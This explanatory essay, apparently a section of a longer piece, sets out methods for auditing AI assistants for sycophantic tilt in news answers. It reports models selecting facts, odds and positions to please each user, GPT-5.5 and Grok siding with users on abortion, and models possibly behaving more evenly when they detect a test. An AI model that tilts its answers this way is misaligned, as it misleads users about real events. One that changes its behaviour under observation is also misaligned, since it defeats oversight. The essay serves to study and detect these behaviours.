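In news answers, a tilt could appear in numbers, such as stated odds, or in wording, such as warmth. Omissions are harder to classify. A summary of the jobs report that leaves out the revisions contains no wrong number and no flattery, so a test that checks only for those could miss it.

Researchers think this kind of selection counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Behaviours that favour a user's position indirectly, for example through selective information, averaged 1.20, about the same as open agreement at 1.13. Conveying deference through tone, or avoiding criticism, averaged 0.21. These ratings roughly match the distinction between a tilt and a kind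 manner.

Few researchers have measured indirect favouritism. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that give in to a user's factual error, and only 16 covered framing, hedging or omission on matters of opinion. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that challenges a model's correct answers, but the least sycophantic on one that covers personal advice.

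The experts also disagreed a lot with each other. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would be perfect, but the average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula linking these figures, a panel of three would have a reliability of only about 0.40, and it would take about 18 experts to reach 0.8. So it would be a mistake to rely on two or three people to judge whether an answer is sycophantic, but they are more likely to agree on whether it mentions the revision to September's jobs figure.

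AI companies' own tests of political even-handedness come closer to a paired design. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. Both tests change the prompt but not the user, so an assistant could pass them and still give different news to two users who typed the same words.

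Timoneda's own experiment did vary the user. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, invented users revealed a political position in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took each user's side, while Google's Gemma declined to take a side with any user. Both behaviours could produce an average of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, so both might look neutral in an audit that reported only averages.

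The experiment also included a trivial topic, pineapple on pizza, and all six systems adapted to the user there. A test of how assistants report news would benefit from a similar control. If an assistant adjusts its account of a minor celebrity story to the user's taste but keeps its account of the job market balanced, it can evidently detect and serve that taste, and something in its training or instructions stops it from doing so on serious news.

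### What could spoil the audit

**Biased judges.** If a judge model overstates how frightening every text is by the same amount, the error cancels out when the auditors subtract one user's score from the other's, but an error that affects one user's answers more than the other's remains. Suppose a warm opening lowers the judge's alarm score by 0.2 even though the facts stay the same, and the share of answers with a warm opening is 60 percentage points higher for the user who likes comfort. The auditors will then measure a false tilt of 0.12, which is above the detection limit.

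Auditors can test for this by giving the judge pairs of answers with identical facts but different warmth, which should get nearly the same alarm score. They can also use pairs with the same tone but different facts, which should get different scores. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used a version of the second method. Its chatbots had identical instructions about tone and format and differed only in how they treated the user's views.

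It helps to use judges from different developers, as Timoneda did, and to compare their scores with people's. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes a concern that researchers often skip that comparison. Feng and colleagues did compare them, and their judge's severity ratings agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the ratings were of errors such as recommending fast music to somebody who wanted to sleep. A news audit can't assume the same agreement, because the automatic labels for fear in the browser audit matched a human's only 74% of the time.

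A user who asks for a cheerful story to read at dinner should get one, and an audit should not count that as a fault. Feng and colleagues label each combination of preference and question by whether the assistant should ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. The assistant should let a taste for comfort dominate when it chooses the dinner story, but ignore it when the user asks for the odds of a recession. Two people can assign these labels before the audit, and only the "ignore" cases should count toward the tilt score.

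Current models may be poor at making this distinction. In Feng and colleagues' test, people recognised 86% of the cases in which a preference was irrelevant, while four models recognised between 6% and 38%, even though the models were instructed to consider whether each memory applied.

**Chance.** Auditors can see how much tilt appears by chance if they run the same profile twice, label the two sets of answers as different users and calculate the score, which should be close to zero. This is worth doing for each model, since even the houseplant memory noticeably shifted one model's sources in Hagar's experiment. An audit that calculates an overall score and four separate scores for each of six assistants produces 30 results. Even if no assistant tilts, one or two of those results will probably be significant at the 5% level, so the auditors should say in advance which result matters most.

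**Models that recognise a test.** A model might behave more evenly when a conversation looks like an experiment. If its tilt disappears in half the runs, a true tilt of 0.2 will be measured as 0.1. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their chatbot's awareness of the research setting didn't explain their results, but they were studying advice on decisions, not news. News auditors could use realistic packets and ask the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test, though its answer would be weak evidence because it may not be accurate.

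An audit can test the wrong product, because researchers usually reach a model through its programming interface, while the public uses an app with the company's own instructions and memory system. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the two can give different results. An audit through the interface is easier to control, so a sensible plan is to run the full audit there and repeat part of it in the app.

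### Testing whether training teaches a tilt

Even a clear tilt wouldn't show that training on approval had caused it. A model trained only to follow instructions might treat the profile line "enjoys news that is reassuring" as an instruction. To find out whether the tilt comes from training or from the prompt, researchers have to give the same profiles to versions of a model from different points in its training.

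Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. These include the version just before preference training, which has learned only from text and example answers. They gave every version three sycophancy tests, which made nine comparisons.

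The models were already sycophantic before preference training, with scores at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it the same or lowered it in the rest. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 89% of the experts had agreed that preference training was the main cause of sycophancy, and these scores should make them less sure.

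An audit that compares a model only just before and just after preference training can miss most of the increase in how often it agrees with users. OLMo 3, for example, agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after learning from example answers, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check.

These results don't rule out approval as a cause. Many of the example answers came from other language models that had gone through preference training, so a tendency to agree could have come from the examples. The three models are also small. And a study of published models can't show what happens when a company trains on ratings from its own users, given while stored memories about them are in the context.

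Researchers can create that situation themselves. They could take a small open model and simulate readers with known tastes, half of whom prefer alarming versions of a story and half comforting ones. The readers would choose between pairs of true summaries, and the researchers would remove any summary that contained a falsehood, so the model could please its readers only by selecting and wording facts. Four copies of the model would get different training:

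| Copy | Cue about the reader's taste | What readers reward | Tilt, if approval teaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Present, right 90% of the time | Their own taste | Yes |
| No cue | Absent | Their own taste | No |
| Shuffled | Present, assigned at random | Their own taste | No |
| Complete | Present, right 90% of the time | All the key facts | No |

The shuffled copy is the most important control. It is trained on the same cues and summaries as the matched copy, but its cues don't predict what readers will reward. If it tilts as much as the matched copy, the tilt comes from the prompt or from the training material in general. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on cold answers for the same reason.

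The researchers would then run the paired-user audit on all four copies and the original model, using stories and cues that didn't appear in training. For example, they might test a model trained on readers who often ask about layoffs with a user who listens to podcasts about the collapse of civilisation, or test a model trained on economic news with a story about an outbreak. If the tilt carries over to the new material, the model has learned a general tendency to serve a user's taste. It has learned a narrower association, which might be easier to remove, if the tilt appears only with the training cues.

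Varying the strength of the simulated readers' taste would also be useful. If readers who pick the matching version 55% of the time produce no measurable tilt and those who pick it 80% of the time produce a large one, the risk depends on how strong real tastes are, and studies of real readers would be needed to measure that. The simulation can show that training on approval can produce a tilt, but not that it has done so in any product.

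The same set-up can test remedies, which may move a problem instead of removing it. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 600 examples of its own most consistent estimates. The extra effect of attributing a belief to the user rather than a third party fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds. But the model became much more responsive to third parties' beliefs, so the total effect of adding a belief fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers asked each question five times instead of once, the total effect rose from 0.51 to 0.77. A developer who measured only the extra effect for users would have concluded that the training had worked very well.

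### What only companies can check

AI companies have the ratings, stored memories and reward models, so they can look for the incentive to tilt as well as the tilt itself.

The easiest check needs no users. A company can give its reward model the gloomy and the bright versions of the jobs report, once with each profile in the context, and calculate

[*R*(gloomy) − *R*(bright)] for the user who likes alarm − [*R*(gloomy) − *R*(bright)] for the user who likes comfort

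If the reward model's scores don't depend on users' tastes, the result is zero, even if bright versions score higher for everyone. A large positive number would mean that training the assistant against this reward model pushes it toward a tilt. The company could find this out before that training began.

It could also examine the preference data directly, checking whether, across similar news questions, the gloomier of two answers tends to be preferred more often when the user's earlier messages show a liking for gloom. In related work on sycophancy, Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user. In all three models, the answers people preferred matched this pattern slightly better than the ones they rejected.

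Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of the others. Companies can therefore score real conversations on a large scale, but the figures don't show whether pushback makes Claude give in or whether people push back more on subjects where it already tends to give in. Conversations about news present the same problem, because people who like alarming news probably ask about more alarming events.

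A randomised trial avoids this. For a small, random share of news questions, the company would hide the user's tastes from the assistant while the assistant selects the facts and odds, and leave everything else unchanged. Among users of the same kind, any average difference in alarm between answers produced with and without the tastes would come from the tastes. The company could also compare thumbs-up rates. To detect a difference of one percentage point around a rate of 50%, it would need about 39,000 ratings in each group, which is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If users rate the answers just as highly when their tastes are hidden, there is little reward for catering to those tastes.

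Such a trial would use sensitive information, since a taste for grim news may reflect a person's mental health. The company could publish the average differences without releasing any conversations, and an outside auditor could check the code that calculated the averages.

### Which results would count

The auditors should write down how they will read each result before they collect any answers.

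| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Facts and odds follow hinted tastes, more so after training on approval | Strong evidence for the risk |
| Facts and odds follow tastes only when a memory states them | The model treats a note as an instruction, so the remedy lies in how it uses memory |
| Answers follow what users expect but not what they like | Belief confirmation, which calls for tests of sycophancy |
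| Only warmth differs | No tilt |
| Gloomy users get calmer news than hopeful ones | Comfort for people who seem worried, which may help them or hide a danger |
| No difference in facts or odds, although the assistant adapts to taste on trivial stories | Evidence against the risk for that version |

The last result requires an estimate that is precise as well as statistically insignificant. With a standard error of 0.035, a measured tilt of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09, which rules out a tilt of 0.1 for the average story. A study of 20 stories that measured the same tilt would have an interval from about −0.20 to 0.24 and would rule out very little.

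An average near zero could also hide opposite tilts on different subjects. For one user, for example, Grok made the climate look safer and governments look more dangerous. The auditors should therefore report each subject separately and retest any that stand out with new stories.

A good result also applies only to the version auditors tested. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. Auditors would have to repeat the test with each major release and use new stories every time, since a company could train its next model on the old stories.
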